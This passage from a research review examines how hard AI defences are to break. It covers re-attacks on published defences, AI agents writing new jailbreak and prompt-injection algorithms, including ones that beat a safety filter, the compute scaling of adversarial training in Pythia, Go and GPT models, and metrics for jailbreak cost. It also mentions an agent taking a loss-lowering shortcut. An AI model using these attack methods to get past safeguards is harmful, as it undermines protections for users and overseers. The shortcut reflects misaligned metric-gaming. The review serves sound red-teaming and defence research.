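The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, whereas the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

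Most individual attempts failed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% succeeded when the agent used MELON, one of the hidden-check defences. But for five of the six model versions tested, the success rate was higher with a filter called PromptGuard than with no defence. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so these rates probably depend heavily on who took part and how often they submitted.

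### What a re-attack can prove

A successful re-attack under the developers' own threat model refutes the score they reported, but not the idea behind the defence. Tramèr and colleagues accept that other versions of the techniques they broke might improve robustness. A successful re-attack also doesn't mean that the attack took little effort. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they left it to others to study how much effort this takes.

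A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In Nasr and colleagues' words, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such failures are hard to interpret. For example, *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, reports a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. The developers also tried an automated attack on AgentDojo, but left it out of the reported adaptive tests because it did little better than the benchmark's original attacks. Either a strong defence or a weak attack could explain that result. *APEX* acknowledges that a broader test would need other attack strategies.

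None of these reviews used a random sample of defences. Athalye and colleagues came closest to covering a whole population, but only for one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues left out defences that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on their list. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover different techniques. All 12 fell to some attack, but we can't infer from this what share of all language-model defences would fall.

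The attackers weren't typical either. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers, and most of his co-authors also specialise in attacking machine-learning models. Croce and Hein's survey depends less on the attacker's skill, because AutoAttack runs the same way on every model.

### Whether AI systems can break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks.

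A search of more than 600,000 papers for image defences found 211 with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. Another 24 simplified defences came from a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if the agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

The most successful agent on the real code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

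The agents often failed before they could attack anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a form suitable for an attack and obtained gradients from 22. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. When an agent obtained gradients but they were masked, it never found the right remedy. Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their versions of the defences may have had poor settings, so breaking one on the benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken. The 21% figure is for models from early 2025, and much of their difficulty was in getting old research code to run.

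A year later, the AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote new attack algorithms for language models. The researchers gave them more than 30 published methods and the results of each. The agents repeatedly wrote a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and used the result to plan the next one. They developed their best general methods on three ordinary models by making each model output random sequences of tokens.

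These methods also worked on Meta-SecAlign, which the agents had not seen during development. On 50 prompt-injection tasks, with 10¹⁸ FLOPs for each attack, the best of these methods succeeded every time. The best earlier automated method, with its settings tuned, succeeded on 82%. In a separate experiment, agents worked directly against a safety filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. They reached a success rate of 80% on 40 unseen harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

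*Claudini* argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated research, which it calls an automated adaptive attack. The safety-filter experiment fits that description better than the Meta-SecAlign result, which came from a stronger general attack not adapted to the defence. Still, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks doubtful.

The agents still depended on people, and most of their progress came from combining published ideas and tuning settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started from GCG alone instead of the full library, its best loss was about 18 times higher. The researchers also chose the practice models and told one agent to stop using a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack. All the resulting algorithms need the target model's weights, so they don't work directly on a model that outsiders can only query.

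### How developers tested one robustness claim in 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that had never trained on attacks. The most robust network on Bunzel's list reached 75.28%. The paper also estimated that training its network took 358 times less computing than training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

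The network represents parts of an image as small rotating arrows, each pulling its neighbours towards its own direction. This is meant to stop a change to a few arrows from spreading, because the others pull them back. The arrows start in random directions, so the network's output varies between runs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. It averages gradients over 20 runs at every step, but contains only two attacks, both forms of APGD.

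They also ran several checks for gradient masking:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 10 iterations | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 iterations | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Perturbations made on an ordinary network | 70.59% |

The first four results look normal. PGD did better with more iterations, and Square Attack did worse than the white-box attacks. But perturbations made on an ordinary network, without access to the new one, lowered accuracy by about six points more than AutoAttack did. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs. It is particularly suspicious here because the two networks have very different designs, which tends to make transfer attacks weak.

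The 76.63% is an average over five trained networks with a standard deviation of 0.76, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap. With the transfer attack included, robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below that of the best adversarially trained networks. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the AutoAttack figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

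Some of the robustness is probably real, since masked gradients don't affect Square Attack and accuracy under it was still 81.81%. But the robustness is sensitive to the network's settings. When Habibi and colleagues let the arrows rotate in four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that the extra dimensions let perturbations get around the arrows' pull on one another. Alternatively, the two-dimensional version may keep gradient-based attacks from finding some perturbations that would work.

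An attack designed for the rotating arrows would help decide between these explanations, but Habibi and colleagues did not report one. They also trained a version without the random starting directions, and its robust accuracy was 76.81%. This version's output doesn't vary, so other researchers could test it with all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack.

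## Experiments that increase training and attack compute together

Researchers have to vary both training and attack compute to learn whether more adversarial training would have stopped an attack, and whether a longer attack would then have succeeded anyway. Re-attacking a finished defence doesn't show either. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the training of image classifiers but measured robustness with a fixed attack. Howe and colleagues varied both training and attack compute for language models, most of them small enough to train and attack many times.

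### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues mainly used Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. As classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The team also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Two of the six classification tasks are recognising spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. In two more, the model picks the conversation, out of two, in which an AI assistant was more helpful or more harmless. The other two are artificial tasks in which the model checks whether two passwords match or finds the longer of two words. In the generation task, Qwen2.5 models receive harmful requests, and another language model judges whether they answered.

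All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the input. RandomToken keeps trying random strings. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve one string step by step. BEAST builds a string token by token without gradients and was weaker than GCG in these experiments.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and reports that the middle size was generally the most robust.

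### What adversarial training achieved

The training loop follows the min-max objective:

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the unaltered training data, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy.
4. Start the next round with a longer attack.

GCG ran for 8 iterations per example at the start of training and 64 by the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding useful examples. After the first few rounds, training favoured recent and high-loss examples. The smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which kept the total compute similar.

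On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of a 128-iteration attack, twice the longest used in training, from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training commonly lowers it in image classifiers.

Attacks still succeeded more often when they had more compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula for the odds of success:

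ρ / (1 − ρ) = B · Cᵃ

Here ρ is the attack success rate, C is the attack compute, and a and B are constants fitted to each model. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success, so a success rate of 1% rises to about 2%, and 50% rises to 67%. Adversarial training lowers the success rate at every level of compute, but under this formula a long enough attack can still reach any success rate short of 100%.

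These experiments estimated compute from the number of tokens a model processes. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and training it takes about 6N. To compare models of different sizes, they often expressed compute as a fraction of the amount used for pretraining, the model's original training. An attack that uses one millionth of Pythia's pretraining compute is equivalent to running the model on about 900,000 tokens.

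On the spam task, an attack of that size succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as one such attack, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. This favors the defender, who has to train the model only once, while this attacker has to spend compute again on every input.

### What more training costs the attacker

For each saved copy of a model, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needed per input to succeed on 2% of inputs. If the success rate was 1% after three iterations and 3% after four, they used 3.5 iterations. They plotted this attack compute against the compute spent on adversarial training, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

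A straight line on such a plot means that

A = k · Tˢ

where A is the attack compute, T is the training compute, k is a constant and s is the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.5. Doubling the training compute then multiplies the attacker's bill by √2, or about 1.41. To double the attacker's bill, the defender has to spend four times as much on training, and to multiply it by ten, a hundred times as much. With a slope of 1, both bills would grow at the same rate.

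For a given model, all the measured slopes were below 1, so the attack success rate rises if the attacker and the defender both double their compute. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The slope describes how fast attack compute and training compute grow relative to each other. The amounts also depend on k, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending. The two sides also don't have to increase their compute at the same rate. If a company doubled its training compute while most attackers' compute stayed the same, the attack success rate would fall.

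At the 2% threshold, an attacker who doesn't mind which input the attack succeeds on would need to attack about 50 inputs on average to get one success, which would take about 50 times the plotted compute. An attacker who needs success on one particular input might need far more compute. Because GCG attacked each input separately, the plot doesn't cover attacks that work on many inputs at once.

Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, and that training against attacks on the model's internal activations instead might change the slopes in the defender's favour. A more efficient attack on the finished model would shift the lines in the attacker's favour.

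### Whether larger models favour the defender

Increasing the model's size helped the defender in a way that training the same model more did not. The plotted lines for larger models lay further towards high attack compute and low training compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even if the slope for each model stays below 1.

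Larger models gained partly because they needed fewer attacked examples to learn. Attacks on them also take more compute simply because every iteration runs the larger model. But adversarial training takes more compute for the same reason, and larger models needed more total FLOPs to reach the same robustness. They have an advantage in training only when adversarial training compute is measured relative to pretraining compute.

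Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested part of this trend with Howe and colleagues' public data, after registering the method of analysis in advance. The analysis asks how much adversarial training a Pythia model needs before a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeds on no more than 10% of inputs. The spam data contain two training runs for each of eight sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. All 16 runs reached the target, and the training compute they needed grew roughly as

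N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training compute. Its pretraining takes ten times as much, because every Pythia model saw the same amount of text. From the smallest model to the largest, the adversarial training needed fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to about 0.03%.

This fits Howe and colleagues' suggestion. On inputs of the same length, 128 iterations of GCG also take ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, so at this target the attacker's compute per input grows tenfold while the defender's compute grows fourfold. The exponents for three other tasks were also below 0.60, although for the word-length task the interval was too wide to show whether defence compute grows more slowly than pretraining compute.

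When Canale left out the largest model, the formula still predicted the compute needed to attack it within the margin of error. But that extrapolation is short compared with the distance to a frontier model, and the training procedure was not the same at every size. Smaller models were trained for more rounds and exposed to strong attacks later, which probably raised the compute measured for attacking them and made the growth with size look slower than it is. The four smallest models did share a procedure, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show how fast attack compute grows with size.

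The exponent might also rise with model size. Suppose the required compute has two parts, one growing as N^0.4 and the other as N^1.2, and the first makes up 90% of the total in a small model. The overall exponent is the average of the two exponents, weighted by each part's share of the total, so it starts at 0.48. In a model a thousand times larger, the second part makes up about 97% of the total and the overall exponent is about 1.17. Canale found a hint of such a rise in the spam data, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

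Canale's target assumes that attackers run GCG for 128 iterations, whatever the size of the model. This assumption is a larger source of uncertainty, because real attackers can run GCG for longer or switch to a better method. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studies attacks written by language models and predicts their success from the gap in general ability between the attacking model and the model it attacks. If attackers' models improve along with the models they attack, a trend measured with one fixed attack will overstate the defender's gain.

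An attack that takes more compute per attempt isn't necessarily less likely to succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models took more compute to attack without a matching gain in resistance to jailbreaks. The extra compute may make little difference to an attacker who needs only a few attempts, especially if the model's owner runs the hardware.

The data therefore support a growing advantage for defenders in this model family against this attack. They don't show whether, or at what point, that advantage would outweigh slopes below 1 for much larger models and attackers who keep improving their methods.

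### Attacks of another kind or in another position

The effort needed to break a model also depends on whether the attack resembles those used in training. Training against GCG also improved robustness to BEAST at every model size, and further training kept improving robustness to both. This is encouraging because BEAST searches differently, but both attacks add text at the end of the input, and BEAST is the weaker of the two.

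Training against a weak attack gave much less protection from a strong one, as it had for image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. After small Pythia models were trained against RandomToken, the weaker attack, GCG's success rate on them fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited even less. In Canale's analysis, none of the models trained this way reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks.

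Howe and colleagues then moved the attack text, first inserting it 90% of the way through the input so that some ordinary text followed it. On the spam task, larger Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The result also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed robust at the new position on spam but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

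When the attack text came at the beginning of the input, it avoided much of the protection that training had given, and none of the models was reliably robust. Howe and colleagues had only one training run per model size for this test, because each iteration of an attack takes much more compute when the text is at the start. A language model can reuse its calculations for any text before a change, but has to redo those for everything after it.

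These classifiers seem to have learned partly to resist odd text in a particular place, which resembles the blind spots that Zhang and colleagues found in image classifiers. An attacker who can choose where to put the text can avoid needing the compute shown in the 2% plots, which apply only to text at the end. A defender could train against attacks in many positions, but would have to spend compute finding them.

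### Nine rounds of training in Go

A robust system should be easier to build for the board game Go, because the rules limit an attacker to legal moves and KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet in earlier work, researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, that won 97% of its games. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that even amateurs can learn to avoid. The adversary was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

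In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by repeated adversarial training. In each round, they first trained KataGo on games played about 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, which it could query without seeing the weights.

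The strength of KataGo's play depends on its "visits", the number of steps it searches before each move. The adversary trained first against a KataGo that searched very little, then against one that searched more as its win rate improved. Compute is in GPU-days, each one day's work by a single V100 graphics processor:

| Round | Compute for defence | Compute for attack | Most visits the adversary trained against |
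|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Learning to resist a known adversary took little compute. With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary, and it also resisted earlier ones. Finding the next attack took much more compute, and a defender who trains this way has to do both. Over the nine rounds, defence training took 282 GPU-days and attack training took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

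This training did not make KataGo robust to new attacks. The adversary from round 9 beat the final version in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits. Both visit counts are well above the level needed for superhuman play. Training this adversary and all the earlier ones it was developed from took 7,337 GPU-days, which is 26% of the compute used to train the final KataGo, including KataGo's original training.

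Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against only the final version. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training, less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%. Another new adversary, trained from a different starting point, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

### Whether attacks became harder to find

In the table, attacks appear to take more compute after the first few rounds. In round 1, the adversary advanced to an opponent with 1,024 visits after at most 238 GPU-days. In round 5, the adversary had only reached an opponent with 32 visits after 862 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the versions of KataGo from rounds 5, 6 and 8 may have become more robust, in that finding a successful attack took more training time, even though such attacks still existed.

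They consider it equally plausible that the adversaries kept refining a poor strategy instead of finding a better one, because each started from the previous one. The adversary from round 9 could beat every earlier version of KataGo, so those versions were vulnerable all along. Progress in round 9 was also faster than in rounds 5, 6 and 8, which doesn't fit a steady increase in difficulty.

The rounds are hard to compare because they ended for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues stopped some after a set amount of training and others once the adversary was winning often enough. They estimate that a better training schedule would have saved about 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days used in round 4.

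The new adversaries give more direct evidence, but the results depend on how much KataGo searches. At 256 visits, one of them won more than 60% of games against the final defended version after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the defended version was much harder to beat. One of the new adversaries won only 5% of games against it after 2,434 GPU-days, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo after 2,223.

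Even this doesn't establish how much effort an attack needs. Tseng and colleagues define robustness to training compute as the least compute that could train a successful adversary, and a failed adversary doesn't set a lower limit on that amount. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so an adversary that has stalled at 4% might still improve with more training.

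Meanwhile, KataGo's developer had been training the main version on positions from known attacks. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

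This took 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the adversary whose win rate had dropped to 3%. Both started from the same earlier adversary. Tseng and colleagues suspect the 1,098-GPU-day run was slow because of its long training schedule and an unlucky choice of strategy. They don't believe the newer KataGo was easier to exploit. The attacker's training alone can apparently cause differences in effort this large.

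### From small systems to frontier models

Small classifiers let Howe and colleagues measure how robustness changes with compute, because they could train many sizes, attack each saved copy at many strengths, and tell immediately whether an answer was wrong. Their results apply fairly directly to the classifiers that companies use to filter a model's inputs and outputs. But the slopes they measured come from one way of training and a few automated attacks. A frontier model answers open-ended requests, often has several defences at once, and faces human attackers who can invent new approaches.

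The Go experiments test a different assumption, that a capable enough system will also be robust. KataGo is superhuman and still loses to strategies that amateurs can recognise, so high average performance doesn't guarantee robustness. These results are no basis for predicting the win rate or effort of attacks on language models, because KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself and most of the successful adversaries exploited the same weakness in judging rings of stones.

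The closest frontier-scale experiment so far is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacking model to find prompt injections while a varied group of defending models learned to resist them. Training the attacker took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In earlier trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, as the Go adversaries may have done. Training against many defenders made its attacks more varied.

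In a smaller, controlled experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed, even if the fixed attacker could query the defender and revise its attempts. Attack success also rose with the number of queries, as it had with compute against Howe and colleagues' classifiers.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a simulated exercise with scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red's average success rate fell from one OpenAI model to the next and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. On other attacks and tasks kept out of training, many chosen to be hard, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89%. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

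These results show that adversarial training can substantially reduce the success of a strong automated attacker at this scale. But GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out the exercise, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that it missed. The falling success rate also doesn't give a slope like those for Pythia, because successive GPT models differ in much more than their adversarial training. Measuring such a slope would require giving several copies of the same frontier model different amounts of adversarial training, then attacking each with increasing amounts of compute.

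## Measuring the cost of the first successful attack on a language model

Measuring the compute needed to break one finished model is much simpler than measuring how that amount changes with training. Ehghaghi and colleagues made the simpler measurement for small language models from three families. Their results depend heavily on which attack they used and how soon they stopped it.

### Risk-compute curves

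Each trial combines one harmful request with one attack. At every step, the attack produces a prompt, the model answers, and another language model judges whether the answer is harmful. The trial ends at the first answer judged harmful or at the step limit λ.

For each limit, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the risk R(λ), which is the share of requests that broke within λ steps, and the average compute per request:

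C(λ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ c(t), with t running from 1 to the smaller of λ and tᵢ

N is the number of requests, c(t) is the compute for step t, and tᵢ is the step at which the attack on request i first succeeds. A request adds no more compute after that step. Plotting R against C for increasing limits gives the risk-compute curve.

Suppose every step takes 5 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs) and there are four requests. One breaks at step 1, one at step 2, one at step 4, and one never breaks:

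| Step limit | Risk | Average compute per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 50% | 8.75 TFLOPs |
| 3 | 50% | 11.25 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 75% | 13.75 TFLOPs |
| 10 | 75% | 21.25 TFLOPs |

With a limit of two steps, one request uses 5 TFLOPs and the other three use 10 each, for a total of 35 TFLOPs, or 8.75 per request.

Compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request at the lowest limit where the attack breaks at least half the requests. Here it is 8.75 TFLOPs. The compute per successful attack is higher, at 17.5 TFLOPs, because the attacker used 35 TFLOPs in total and broke two requests.

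Average efficiency summarises the whole curve. It is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute:

AE = (∫ R dC) / C(λmax)

In the example, the area from step 1 to step 10 is about 9.84, and dividing it by 21.25 gives 0.46. This is roughly the average risk over the range of compute tested, and a higher value means that the attack succeeded sooner. The value also depends on the limit. If the researchers had stopped at step 4, the same attack on the same requests would have scored 0.31.

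Average efficiency has no unit by this definition, but the published tables give it as risk per TFLOP. The values appear to have been divided by compute a second time. Compute to 50% risk is easier to interpret, so the comparisons below use it and the attack success rate.

### Three attacks on models from three families

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose attacks that need very different amounts of compute. JailBroken, which needs the least, puts the request into one of eight fixed templates, chosen at random at each step. PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. GCG, the gradient-based search over tokens, tries 128 candidate replacements at each step. Each step therefore takes about as much compute as running the model on the prompt 131 times, plus the compute to generate the answer and judge it.

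They ran each attack for up to ten steps on the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The results for nine of the models were as follows, with compute in TFLOPs and the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | ∞ (31%) | ∞ (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
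| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | ∞ (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The four Tulu 3 models are the same model at successive stages of training. The base model has been trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

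The model was hardest to break after SFT. The templates' success rate rose with each later stage, from 50% to 67% and then 90%, while the compute needed to reach 50% risk fell by half. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO relied on fixed data with few attacks in it and that RLVR's rewards gave refusals too little weight, but they did not test either explanation. A company that releases the final stage by default may be releasing a model that is easier to break than an earlier one.

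These results provide little evidence about adversarial training, because none of these stages is defined by attacking the current model and training it on the successful attacks. The closest example in the table is Qwen3 4B SafeRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language.

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7B Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5B model, but most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times the size. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant to the attack. The success rate of template attacks fell only from 99% to 94%.

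The absolute numbers are doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per step. At two operations per parameter per token, the judge alone would use at least 29 TFLOPs per step. Yet the table lists an average of only 8.2 TFLOPs, judge included, for templates to break half the requests on the smallest model. Comparisons between models are more reliable, but the judge uses about as much compute on a small target as on a large one. For attacks that need little compute, this hides part of the increase from smaller to larger targets.

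### Whether safety training raised the cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that safety training with reinforcement learning makes attacks take more effort overall. Comparing Qwen3 4B with its SafeRL version supports this for two of the three attacks. The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose by 43% for PAIR and by 16% for templates. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the templates' rate barely changed.

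GCG's success rate rose from 36% on the original model to 67% on the SafeRL version, where it reached 50% risk after 189 TFLOPs. The results were similar on a second test set, JailbreakBench, where GCG's success rate rose from 28% to 63%. The two tests are only partly independent, because some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench.

The researchers attribute this to SafeRL having trained on natural language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens that such training doesn't cover. This could explain why the training gave no protection from GCG, but not why it made the model easier to break. The training may have changed how the model begins its answers, which would matter because this version of GCG searches for text that makes a particular opening more likely. We can't tell from the experiment whether that happened.

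Where the training helped, it helped unevenly. PAIR was more successful against the SafeRL version than against the original at low compute, and less successful only at higher compute. With the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on the SafeRL version varied about fivefold by type of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. An attacker interested only in cybercrime would therefore need much less compute than the overall figure suggests.

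The cheapest attack matters most to an attacker who can choose. Templates are the cheapest attack in every row of the table, so for that attacker, safety training raised the cost of succeeding on half the requests on Qwen3 4B by about 16%. The increase under PAIR is larger, but it doesn't help against someone who uses templates.

### What an infinite cost means

Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite when an attack fails to break half the requests within ten steps, however close it came. PAIR and GCG therefore both have an infinite cost on the SFT model, though PAIR broke 42% of requests and GCG broke 31%.

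Ten steps is very short for GCG. Nasr and colleagues give its usual length as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one request. Ten steps with 128 candidates each come to 1,280, about 1/200 of that. GCG's "infinite" cost on the original Qwen3 4B model therefore shows only that the attack started slowly, not how a full run would end. The original and SafeRL models might end up equally easy to break, even if the attack progresses faster on one of them.

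In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a newer gradient-based attack on 40 open models, with no limit on rounds. The attack succeeded against every model on every request tested. Against Qwen3 4B, it needed a median of 5 rounds, a mean of 10.13 and a maximum of 68.

More steps don't always help. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a transfer attack, in which they used GCG to optimise text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then sent that text to Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose over the first few steps and levelled off at 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench. The infinite cost may be a better description here, but only of this attack with this small model as its source.

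### Unbroken requests and the average

Researchers have to decide how to count requests that never broke. In the four-request example, leaving out the unbroken one gives an average of 2.3 steps to success, which is too low because that request was the hardest to break. Counting it as ten steps, the limit, gives 4.25. If the limit had been 100 steps and it had still not broken, the average would have been 26.75, even with the same results for the other three. The step by which half the requests had broken would be 2 with either limit.

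Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the event being studied. They call a case right-censored if the event had not happened by the last observation, and they use survival analysis to handle such cases. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply these methods to attacks on AI agents. They tried up to ten attack plans per request, with up to ten conversational turns in each, and recorded the number of the first plan that succeeded.

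These numbers give an estimate of the discovery curve D(s), the probability that an attack has succeeded by plan s. The estimate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which can handle trials that end at different times. The method calculates the success rate at each plan from only the requests that are still unbroken and under test, then combines the rates. This works if the trials that ended early without a successful attack were neither unusually easy nor unusually hard.

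To summarise the curve in one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(s_max)

The name stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. If the steps in the four-request example were plans, the sum over the first ten plans would be 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 7 × 0.75 = 6.5. Breaking all four requests with the first plan would give the maximum of 10. "Restricted" refers to the limit on the number of plans, which is ten here. A request still unbroken at that limit counts as having lasted at least ten plans, not as impossible to break.

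They also estimate the hazard, which is the probability that a request breaks on the next plan, given that it hasn't broken yet. Hazards can be compared between conditions while taking into account that some requests are harder than others. On one Qwen model, the hazard for attacks in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times that for attacks in English (95% interval). Conversation records suggested that the model often failed to complete the harmful task in Telugu because it used its tools badly, so the lower hazard need not mean that it was safer. A model can take more effort to break because it is less capable, as well as because it refuses more.

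### Why the mean and median differ

Even without a limit, the mean can be several times the median. Suppose 90 of 100 requests have a one-in-two chance of breaking at each step and the other ten have a one-in-a-hundred chance. The easy requests take 2 steps on average and the hard ones take 100, so the overall mean is 11.8 steps, 10 of which come from the hard requests. The median is only 2, because more than two thirds of all requests break within two steps.

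The relevant measure depends on the attacker's goal. The median describes the compute needed for a typical request, and the mean multiplied by the number of requests gives the compute needed to succeed on all of them. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request may need far more compute than the median or the mean. If any harmful answer will do, the attacker can try many requests briefly and drop the hard ones.

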